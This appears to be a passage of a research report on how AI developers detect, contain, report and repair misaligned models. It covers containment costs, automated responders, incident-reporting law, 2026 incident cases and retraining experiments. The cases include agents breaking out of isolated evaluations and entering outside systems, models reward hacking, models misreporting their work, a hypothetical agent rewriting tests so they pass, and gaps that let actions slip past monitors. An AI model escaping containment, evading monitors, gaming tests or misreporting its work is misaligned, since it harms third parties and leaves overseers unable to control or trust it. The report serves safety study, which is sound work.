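The developer should also consider other models built from the same weights. A version retrained for customer service, for example, may have kept the tendency. Any version that serves as a monitor or automated investigator needs attention first, because responders may be relying on its judgement of the incident.

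### How much of the model to stop

After confirming a case, the developer can do anything from ending one session to withdrawing the model. The following table gives invented costs for the example agent, which runs 10,000 sessions a day, each worth $20.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the session | Further attempts in that session | All other sessions | $20 once |
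| Remove one tool from every session | Attempts that need the tool | Attempts by other means | $40,000 a day if a fifth of sessions need it |
| Require a person's approval for the riskiest 5% of actions | Attempts that the person recognises | Attempts that look harmless or use other actions | 139 reviewers at one minute per action |
| Switch to an older model | All attempts by the suspect model | Attempts by the older model | $50,000 a day if its work is worth a quarter less |
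| Pause every session | All attempts during the pause | The same tendency after the restart | $200,000 a day |
| Withdraw the model without a replacement | All later attempts | Harm already done | $200,000 a day for as long as the model would have been useful |

At the original rates, 2.8 harms get through each day. Pausing every session prevents them all, at about $71,000 per harm. If seven out of ten attempts need a particular tool, removing it prevents nearly two harms a day at about $20,000 each, provided the model doesn't find another way to cause them. If the older model attempts harm half as often, switching to it costs about $36,000 per harm prevented. Removing the tool costs the least per harm here because most attempts depend on it, but the developer may not know that on the first day.

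This uncertainty is a reason to start with a broad pause after a serious case and narrow it as investigators learn more. The pause prevents further harm while they find out which restriction would help, though it doesn't reduce the rate of harm after the restart. For a minor case, pausing only one session at first makes more sense.

Withdrawing a model can itself do harm if customers depend on it. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorise drastic measures against AI systems if they know that society can cope with the disruption. The same probably applies to a company's managers. Managers who keep an older model ready and have practised switching to it can act on weaker evidence than those whose only alternative is to turn the service off.

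### Automated responders

Automatic responses can save most of the assessment time. The simplest kind is a fixed rule that pauses a session when the monitor's score exceeds a threshold. A developer could also let a language model investigate alarms and choose what to shut down. This would be more flexible, but it would add the language model's mistakes to the monitor's.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four language models as responders to simulated computer break-ins. In each episode, an attacker stole login details through a deceptive email, moved between machines and tried to remove data. The responder could read logs, emails and alerts, and could isolate a machine, block a web domain or reset a user's account. It had 15 steps, and the attack continued unless the responder contained it.

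Each model played 40 episodes. Barnes reports a "false positive rate" of 45–82.5%, which is the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment action, not the share of harmless actions flagged. The fourth column below shows the number of those episodes divided by the number in which the model took any containment action.

| Model | Episodes with containment action | Episodes with a wrong action | Wrong action, where it acted at all | Average step of first action |
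|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often also acted against something harmless. Only 38–54% of their containment actions came after they had fetched trusted evidence about the target. In a real company, some of the wrong actions would have cut off working machines or locked people out of their accounts.

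Barnes describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated because it waited longer and made wrong interventions in fewer episodes. But it took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes. When it did act, it made at least one mistake in 72% of episodes, a rate similar to the other models'. Its lower overall error rate seems to come mainly from acting less often, and in a real incident the attack would have continued while it waited. GPT-5.2 acted early enough to interrupt the attack before it spread to other machines, but made mistakes in more episodes. With only 40 episodes per model, these differences are uncertain.

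Every episode contained a real attack, so the test doesn't show how the models would respond to a false alarm. The scoring penalised wrong actions but not failures to act, and the attacker followed a fixed sequence. Barnes also didn't compare the models with human responders. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may show more restraint.

The evidence also contained text planted to mislead the responder, and the most effective kind influenced the responder's commands in 15–25% of episodes. A responder investigating a misaligned model would similarly have to read text written by that model.

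A developer could therefore limit an automated responder to measures that do little harm if mistaken and are easy to undo. Wrongly pausing one session delays the agent by half an hour, while wrongly shutting off a server may interrupt hundreds of people's work. NIST suggests automating some containment, such as isolating an infected computer, and also letting people choose measures themselves. For the agent in the example, the software could hold an outgoing message immediately and page an engineer to decide about everything else.

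### What the law requires developers to report

Of the laws considered here, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the most specific about models that deceive their developers. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

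SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm.

The remaining category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. No actual harm is required, but the behaviour must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. SB 53 also excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. On a plain reading, unexpected deception in a test of something else would still count.

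An agent that openly tries to read another team's passwords, and fails, would fall outside all four of SB 53's categories. A model that disguised a command to get past a scanner and see other systems' answers to a problem would come closer to fitting one, but the developer could argue that the attempt does not show a catastrophic risk. SB 53 covers some of the misaligned models that monitoring catches before they do harm, but probably misses most.

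New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) will apply from January 1, 2027. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a duty to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has occurred. A safety incident includes an event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as autonomous behaviour that no user requested. This wording would cover many more of the cases that monitoring catches early.

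However, that description appears to follow the version that the governor signed in December 2025. The governor signed an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* says it replaced much of the text with language similar to California's but kept several of the original provisions. If New York also adopted California's definition of an incident, a misaligned model caught before it does harm will count only in cases of serious deception. Developers should rely on the amended section 1422, which governs reporting, rather than on summaries of the earlier act. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the penalty for failing to report can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

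Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that the two-day limit also applies when the provider has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model caused the disruption, and that other serious harms have their own deadline.

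These deadlines apply to events that have already happened, so a blocked attempt would probably not trigger them. A model's break-in to another company's systems might require a report within five days, even if responders stopped the model before it took anything. The code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* points out.

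A report that arrives days later can't stop the attempt that prompted it, though it may help regulators warn other developers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it lets them decide how quickly to respond. The law's 15-day reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors little of its models' activity will discover and report few incidents.

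## What have developers done after detecting misbehaviour?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work after finding that their models had misbehaved. Six cases are public in enough detail to compare. In February, Anthropic noticed that its model Claude Mythos Preview was reward hacking in training. Some months later, OpenAI's long-running model got past limits on its access while staff were trying it out. In July, agents running on other OpenAI models broke out of isolated cybersecurity evaluations and into Hugging Face's systems.

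Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three further incidents, in which Claude models entered real computer systems without authorisation. The models were taking cybersecurity tests in an outside company's environment, which was connected to the internet by mistake. On September 20, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline during training reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly in OpenAI's own safety tests.

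| Case | Who noticed, and when | What the developer stopped | What it changed | What came before the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking by Mythos Preview (February) | Anthropic, during training | The training run, which lost three days' progress | Model and training tasks | Return to an earlier version of the model |
| OpenAI's long-running model (reported in July) | OpenAI, during limited internal use | Staff access | Model, monitoring and tests | Replay of earlier failures |
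| Attack on Hugging Face (July) | An OpenAI team saw early signs in late May; OpenAI made the link on July 20 | Evaluations, much tool use in research, and two weeks of some training | Monitoring, containment, alignment training and response rules | Separate checks of each type of work |
| Unauthorised access by Claude models (disclosed July 30) | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Monitoring, containment and rules for outside testers | New monitor and stronger isolation |
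| Contact with a chatbot (September 20) | OpenAI's monitor, within 15 minutes | The run, then all training and tool use with the most capable models | Containment, monitoring and shutdown; OpenAI gave up the model | Attempts to break the new safeguards, then fixes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | OpenAI, in tests before release | The release | OpenAI plans more training from the same base model | No release of this version |

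### Who noticed, and after how long

The September case is the best example of runtime monitoring raising an alarm in time for people to act. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, says that the agent received its first outside reply at 9:50, the monitor raised its most serious alert at 10:02, and a reviewer saw the alert at 10:05. This fits Business Today's account that the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

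One fast alarm is weak evidence of high recall. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, adds that OpenAI looked back and found other agents that had reached outside services in a similar way. The monitor had rated some of these cases as less severe than the company expected. Some alerts were also misread. When an agent came back without the information it wanted, this was sometimes taken as a sign that it had failed to get out of the isolated environment, although its requests had already left it.

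OpenAI took much longer to recognise the July attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw agents communicating without permission and gaining internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not recognise the significance of this. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems from July 11, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. On July 19, a security alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI started the investigation that traced the attack to the company's own agents. OpenAI made the link nine days after the break-in began and nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw the warning signs.

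OpenAI's monitors had not covered those evaluations, but the company has since replayed the recorded activity through its expanded system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay may overstate the monitor's performance, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve recall on the same kinds of behaviour. It also can't show whether responders would have understood the alert. In May, people saw the behaviour themselves, but the warning led to no effective response.

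Both companies found some incidents only by searching old records. On June 18, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public medicine spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical-services portal and opened some private files. According to Mediafax, OpenAI discovered this on August 11, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on September 10. The authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data.

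OpenAI's disclosure of the July attack prompted the review in which Anthropic found its three incidents. Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier work on monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of the records.

Outsiders may also notice incidents that a developer has not confirmed. Transluce, an AI evaluation organisation, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a US Department of Education website (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI had not confirmed this, though it was reviewing other incidents on government sites and had warned the agencies involved.

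### What the developers stopped

OpenAI took far longer to stop the September run than to detect the problem. Staff ended the run by hand at 12:34, about two and a half hours after the alert. An automatic stop should have ended it earlier but failed, and Infobae reports that this caused confusion about whether to end the run. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, responders should have paused the run by about 10:35, roughly two hours before it ended.

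The delay did little damage. The agent was trying to identify the author of a blog post, and it sent the chatbot 19 requests, including a test question about the capital of France. Infobae observes that lawmakers were calling for an off switch when this case showed that OpenAI already had one and had been slow to use it.

OpenAI has since introduced a central system for stopping its models, called Control Room. According to The Insider's Russian-language news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before the model produces each answer. Once someone decides to stop a task, Control Room rejects further requests, and the model halts within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it is working again, at least for research on the most advanced models.

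The 35 seconds are counted from the decision, but most of the delay in September came before it. The monitor can also trigger a stop itself, which could save more time but also makes its false alarms more disruptive.

The pauses also differed in how much work they covered. After the July attack, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, but only on its latest models intended for deployment. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the internal model mainly responsible for the attack.

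The September pause was broader, although OpenAI considered the incident much less serious. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company's decision to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on October 1, which means its 11 days count from the day of the incident. But OpenAI first stopped only the affected run and decided on the wider pause later. It announced that decision on September 25, so the wider pause may have lasted as little as six days.

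Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal evaluations. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a task together with the tools and scoring rules that a model learns from. By August 31, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for human review and others for an improved monitor.

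Stopping a model can also come too late to undo what it has done. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its results to a public site against instructions, OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited the model's method. This did no obvious harm, but if the model had posted a password or dangerous research, OpenAI could not have taken it back.

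### What each response changed

In the February case, Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview addressing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier, before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training environments so that the model would not learn them again.

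Going back to an earlier version of the model is an attractive repair because the developer does not have to find the habit in the weights. However, it works only if a clean earlier version exists, and the longer the delay, the more training is lost. Anthropic lost three days of training in February. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it did not detect the tendency to reward hack until late in training, when going back would have meant losing much more.

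OpenAI retrained the long-running model, added a new monitor, and built new tests from the failures it had observed. It reports that when its models improved on these tests, they also behaved more safely in use. This is evidence that the tests reflect how safely the models behave in use, though OpenAI gives no figures.

The response to the July attack was the broadest. OpenAI extended monitoring to the kinds of evaluation it had not been monitoring, strengthened the isolation of its research systems, and began training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. It is also building training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, because some of the agents had adopted goals from one another. It wrote clearer rules for which teams must respond and who can stop a run or approve a restart. These rules address the failure in May, which better monitoring alone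 might not have prevented.

Changing the tasks and instructions may be among the most effective responses. The evaluation involved in the July attack had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had correctly solved before the attack. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the attack. OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to compromise the company's systems in this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

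In the earlier formula, this means a much lower base rate b with the same weights. The tendency could return whenever someone runs the model in another setting, so this is not a repair. The result also comes from only one evaluation, which OpenAI built after the event. But if it holds more widely, a developer that cannot yet repair a model can still reduce the number of attempts its monitor has to catch.

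Anthropic drew similar lessons from its own incidents, in which outside testers had told Claude that it had no internet access when it did. This may have led the model to doubt that the systems it found were real. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each task can be solved and to phrase limits as instructions, such as an order not to use the internet. It also built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It modified the version used in training so that the model would not learn to evade the monitor.

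Anthropic has not announced a fix for the models involved. Its preliminary investigation points to motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its targets are real, and to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier reports on its models but had not solved them before the incidents.

In September, OpenAI mainly changed the containment. It added two independent layers of blocking, either of which should be enough to prevent the same kind of access, and began improving its detection of unusual network activity. According to Mediafax, the model involved will not return to training, and OpenAI plans a new run with additional alignment measures and tests. But the new run could produce the same tendency if it rewards the same behaviour.

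Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in tests in two ways. It was more often dishonest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Because the problem appeared before release, OpenAI could protect users completely by withholding the model. Runtime monitoring could have done the same only if it had caught every serious attempt. OpenAI still hopes to train future models from the same base, so any part of the problem that comes from the base may reappear.

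### What allowed work to restart

A developer can restart too early if it fixes only the damage it understands. OpenAI did this in early July, before the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' activity had caused an outage in a shared internal service. The security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, but didn't realise what the agents were doing with it. Cybersecurity evaluations then resumed, and by July 8, according to OpenAI, the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and communicate with each other.

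After the attack, OpenAI checked each type of research work separately and let it resume only once it met the new security standard. The company gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to the new systems. This takes longer than restarting everything at once, but a mistaken approval exposes only part of the company's work.

Before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI rated the actions its new safeguards had missed in the replay as low in severity. The examples it published are less reassuring. In one, the model searched other running machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to shut down every program it was allowed to stop on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. Both actions would rate low on the damage done, but might rate higher if judged by what the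 model tried to do.

Before the October restart, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and services that OpenAI had misconfigured. According to the Tribune, OpenAI said it fixed these weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. Harder routes may remain. OpenAI also barred internet access when training resumed, which gives some protection even if the monitor misses an attempt.

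The September incident had already shown why such tests matter. OpenAI's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) had relied on two assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first was false, and the second held on September 20 but less well in the similar cases that the monitor had underrated. A new safety case needs evidence for both. A search by agents working for OpenAI can provide only some of it, because it can find only weaknesses that those agents are able and willing to reveal.

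The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier that year. One could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on October 22, three weeks after OpenAI resumed frontier training.

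Anthropic used a more detailed restart procedure during an earlier pause. In April, it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated each one only after fixing it. Some flawed environments still stayed in training longer than they should have, because human reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false alarms. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss.

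### How willing are developers to stop?

OpenAI reported that its response was very expensive and delayed its frontier research. Anthropic gave up several weeks of work in some training environments. In the spring, before its July discoveries, Anthropic had already responded to a rising risk by moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and pausing most new product features. Commercial pressure therefore does not always prevent a developer from stopping.

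In the September pause, OpenAI halted more work over a less serious incident, which could mean that it had become more willing to stop. But it was also under more pressure by then. Condon notes that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing its agents' conduct on government websites, and that lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down. OpenAI gave the September 20 incident as its reason, but we can't tell whether it would have paused as much work without that pressure.

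OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is also hard to interpret. The company had released the previous version less than a month earlier, so it still had a recent model to sell. thezvi welcomed the decision and pointed out that it left Anthropic in a strong position, which suggests it had a commercial cost. But a model that misreports its own work is a poor product, and Sam Altman said that not releasing it was part of the normal course of business, because it would not have been good for users.

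In July, thezvi complained that people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when this causes a practical problem for a planned deployment. The later cases are partial counterexamples, since both companies also stopped training and evaluations. But the training pauses that have ended lasted days or weeks, and the developer decided when to end them. These cases don't show whether a company would give up its best model for a year, or stay paused if competitors were catching up and it could not find a repair.

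The cases are also too few to show how often developers respond well. All six led to some kind of stop, but even if they were a random sample of detected misbehaviour, that result would be consistent with developers ignoring as many as 39% of cases. The six cases come from only two companies, which supplied most of the evidence themselves and chose much of what to publish.

We also cannot use public reports to estimate how often models misbehave. In September, OpenAI published six other reports of misbehaviour in training and evaluation. In one, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI cautioned that these cases do not show how common such behaviour is, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised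 activity by its agents. That number came from a broad review that began after the July attack, so it depends on how thoroughly the company searched as well as how its agents behaved.

OpenAI's framework for public disclosure doesn't require an incident to have caused harm. But thezvi objects that OpenAI's proposed guidelines for training don't count an attempt as a misalignment incident if a safeguard prevented it or the model strategically abandoned it. A company that left out such attempts would lose evidence about the model's tendencies whenever its monitor prevented one.

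The largest gap concerns warnings that a developer notices but does not act on. Companies have little reason to publish these, and outsiders can rarely find them. We know that an OpenAI team saw the warning signs in late May because the agents later attacked another company and OpenAI investigated. If the agents had stopped by themselves in June, there would probably be no public record of that missed warning.

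## Does detecting misalignment help to repair it?

When a monitor catches an agent opening another team's password file, the developer gets an example of misbehaviour, a record of what led up to it, and a situation it can rerun to see whether the agent does the same again. To repair the agent, the developer also has to find out why it opened the file, or at least find a change in training that makes such acts rarer. Then the developer has to show that the change works in situations other than the one that set off the alarm.

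### From an alarm to a cause

Developers already turn alarms into tests. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, when the company identifies a failure, it often builds a fixed set of tasks around it and runs them on later models to see whether the problem has shrunk or come back. OpenAI did this with the long-running model's failures.

Investigators can also use a known case to decide what to search for. Anthropic's first search for unauthorised access by its models covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, which the company found in August while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

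Anthropic looked for causes by rerunning the models from partway through the first three incidents with edited evidence. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while reasoning that it was in a simulation. It mostly carried on when the edits made a simulation less plausible, and stopped only when the evidence against one was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that it took to be part of the exercise, and it did so significantly less often once investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A log of alarms would show both cases as attacks on real systems. Clearer statements of what was authorised might have prevented much of what Opus 4.7 did, but stronger hints that its surroundings were real would probably have done little to stop Mythos 5.

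The models' written reasoning did not reliably show why they attacked real targets. In July, Anthropic said they seemed to do so because they believed they were in a simulation, which is what the models had written. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and says it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own account.

Anthropic also searched its training data back to the Claude 4 models and found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in training but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding it. Adding more alignment tasks made it rarer in an evaluation not used in training. So a developer can reduce a tendency without being able to explain it, though it is then harder to predict where the tendency will persist.

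In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models may differ from Mythos 5 in more than their alignment training, so the comparison can't show which change helped. They took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% rate may overstate the danger in real use. It is still much too high to consider the misalignment fully repaired.

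Outsiders may soon examine the causes of misalignment as well. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, access to relevant training data and records of changes to training. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will assess, among other things, the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer.

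### When retraining removes only the flagged act

Suppose the agent opens the password file because it puts finishing its task ahead of any limit on its access. The developer, who doesn't know this, replays the flagged sessions and trains the agent to leave other teams' files alone. In 300 replays after the retraining, the agent never opens the file, so by the 3/n rule it probably opens the file less than 1% of the time in that situation.

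The agent still puts finishing the task first. Now that it no longer takes the settings from the file, it rewrites the failing test to pass without them. The fault in the software remains, but the team believes the agent has fixed it.

The following invented figures show what might happen over a million actions.

| Harmful act | Attempts before | Flagged before | Attempts after | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
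| Opening other teams' files | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewriting tests so that they pass | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Everything else | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 10 | 6 |

After the retraining, the agent makes as many harmful attempts as before, but the monitor correctly flags a third fewer of them. This drop in flags could be mistaken for progress, but if the response stops 80% of flagged attempts, the expected number of unstopped harms rises from 2.8 to 5.2. The retraining may still have been worth doing, because a rewritten test usually does less damage than a stolen password.

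The developer could have discovered the problem by testing the agent in situations that share the suspected cause but not the flagged act. For example, the developer could set a task that the agent can finish only by exceeding a spending limit or skipping an approval. If the agent respects those limits no more often after retraining than before, what it learned about files has taught it little about limits in general. The developer has to keep these situations out of the retraining, or the agent may learn to respect spending limits just as narrowly.

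### How well repair has worked in experiments

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) designed the experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* to catch narrow repairs of this kind. They gave research agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to repair, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, and received scores on three to five public benchmarks without seeing the test questions. It wasn't allowed to train the model on answers from a stronger model.

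Chen and colleagues scored each method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which falls below the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, the ordinary average is 55% but the geometric mean is 32%. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, its arithmetic or its ability to follow instructions.

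For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had not been told about. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the behaviour in almost every comparison with Petri, a tool that converses with a model to try to provoke misbehaviour. The Petri result is the cleanest because the researchers had not used Petri scores to choose the methods.

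For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 repairs for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%. The comparison was uneven because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so is partly due to luck. But on three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. Even specialists' first attempts at a repair often fail, so a developer should expect to need many attempts and a quick way to score them.

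Other results show how repairs can fail. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise. A developer that retrains a model on one incident and tests it only on replays of that incident faces a similar risk. A repair can also make a different problem worse. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way when irrelevant parts of a request change, can reinforce misaligned tendencies the model already has.

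For this reason they had Claude Sonnet 5 try to repair all ten failures together in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and they rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The successful method used only about 2,400 training examples, so a repair may not need much training data once someone has found it. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already reported that an automated agent could reduce sycophancy and political bias.

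However, all ten failures were well known and had public benchmarks. A developer whose monitor catches a new failure has only a few transcripts of it. Chen and colleagues call this an unsolved problem and suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Runtime monitoring could contribute most to repair by supplying examples of failures that nobody had thought to test for. Anthropic's pre-release tests, for example, had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The company added such a test after the incidents.

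Rare or slow failures would also take much longer to repair. If a failure appears only in sessions that last three days, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days to test 150 methods, and longer if the failure doesn't appear in every session.

Automated repair needs checking too. Chen and colleagues' monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method hoping to score higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry more about honest mistakes. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that automated alignment research can contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving a developer confident in a model it has failed to align. The danger is greater where people have to judge whether an argument is sound than where a benchmark can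 score the repair.

### Did the model improve, or recognise the test?

OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to repair something closer to deliberate misalignment. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how they trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about principles against scheming before acting. Covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts task-relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini across many kinds of tests.

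That is about a thirtyfold reduction. If the agent in the running example showed the same reduction in ordinary use, the expected number of unstopped harms would fall from 2.8 to about 0.09 with the same monitor. OpenAI warned, though, that rare but serious failures remained, and that the trained models may have become better at recognising tests.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the trained o3 recognises 90% of the tests and never acts covertly in those, but acts covertly in 4% of the tests it doesn't recognise. The measured rate would then be 0.4%, as in the study. In ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, the rate would be 4%, so training would have reduced covert actions about threefold.

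Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI found that models which often "metagame" (roughly, reason about how they are being evaluated) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests helped show which models were safer even where they gave the wrong rate of respecting warnings. But a developer needs that rate to confirm a repair. OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 recommend that developers track how often models recognise tests and set limits beyond which work must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected repairs that made a model more aware of being tested.

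### Why some monitors should stay out of training

A developer with a good monitor will be tempted to use it in training, by lowering the model's reward whenever the monitor flags something. This training favours anything that lowers the monitor's score, whether the model behaves better or misbehaves in ways the monitor doesn't recognise. A low score afterwards is therefore weaker evidence that the model is safe.

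In the September guidelines, OpenAI applies this argument to graders, the automated systems that score a model's work to determine its reward, and proposes that they not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. A grader that sees only actions and answers cannot directly reward reasoning that sounds innocent, so the reasoning remains more useful to a separate monitor. Training could still affect the reasoning indirectly, because a model that learns to present its answers in a certain way may start to present its reasoning that way too.

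OpenAI accidentally broke this rule when graders saw the models' written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) during some training of its recent models. The company analysed the consequences and argued that the models had not become harder to monitor. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside assessment by Redwood Research, mostly agreed. But one accident that apparently did little damage doesn't show that graders could safely see the reasoning all the time.

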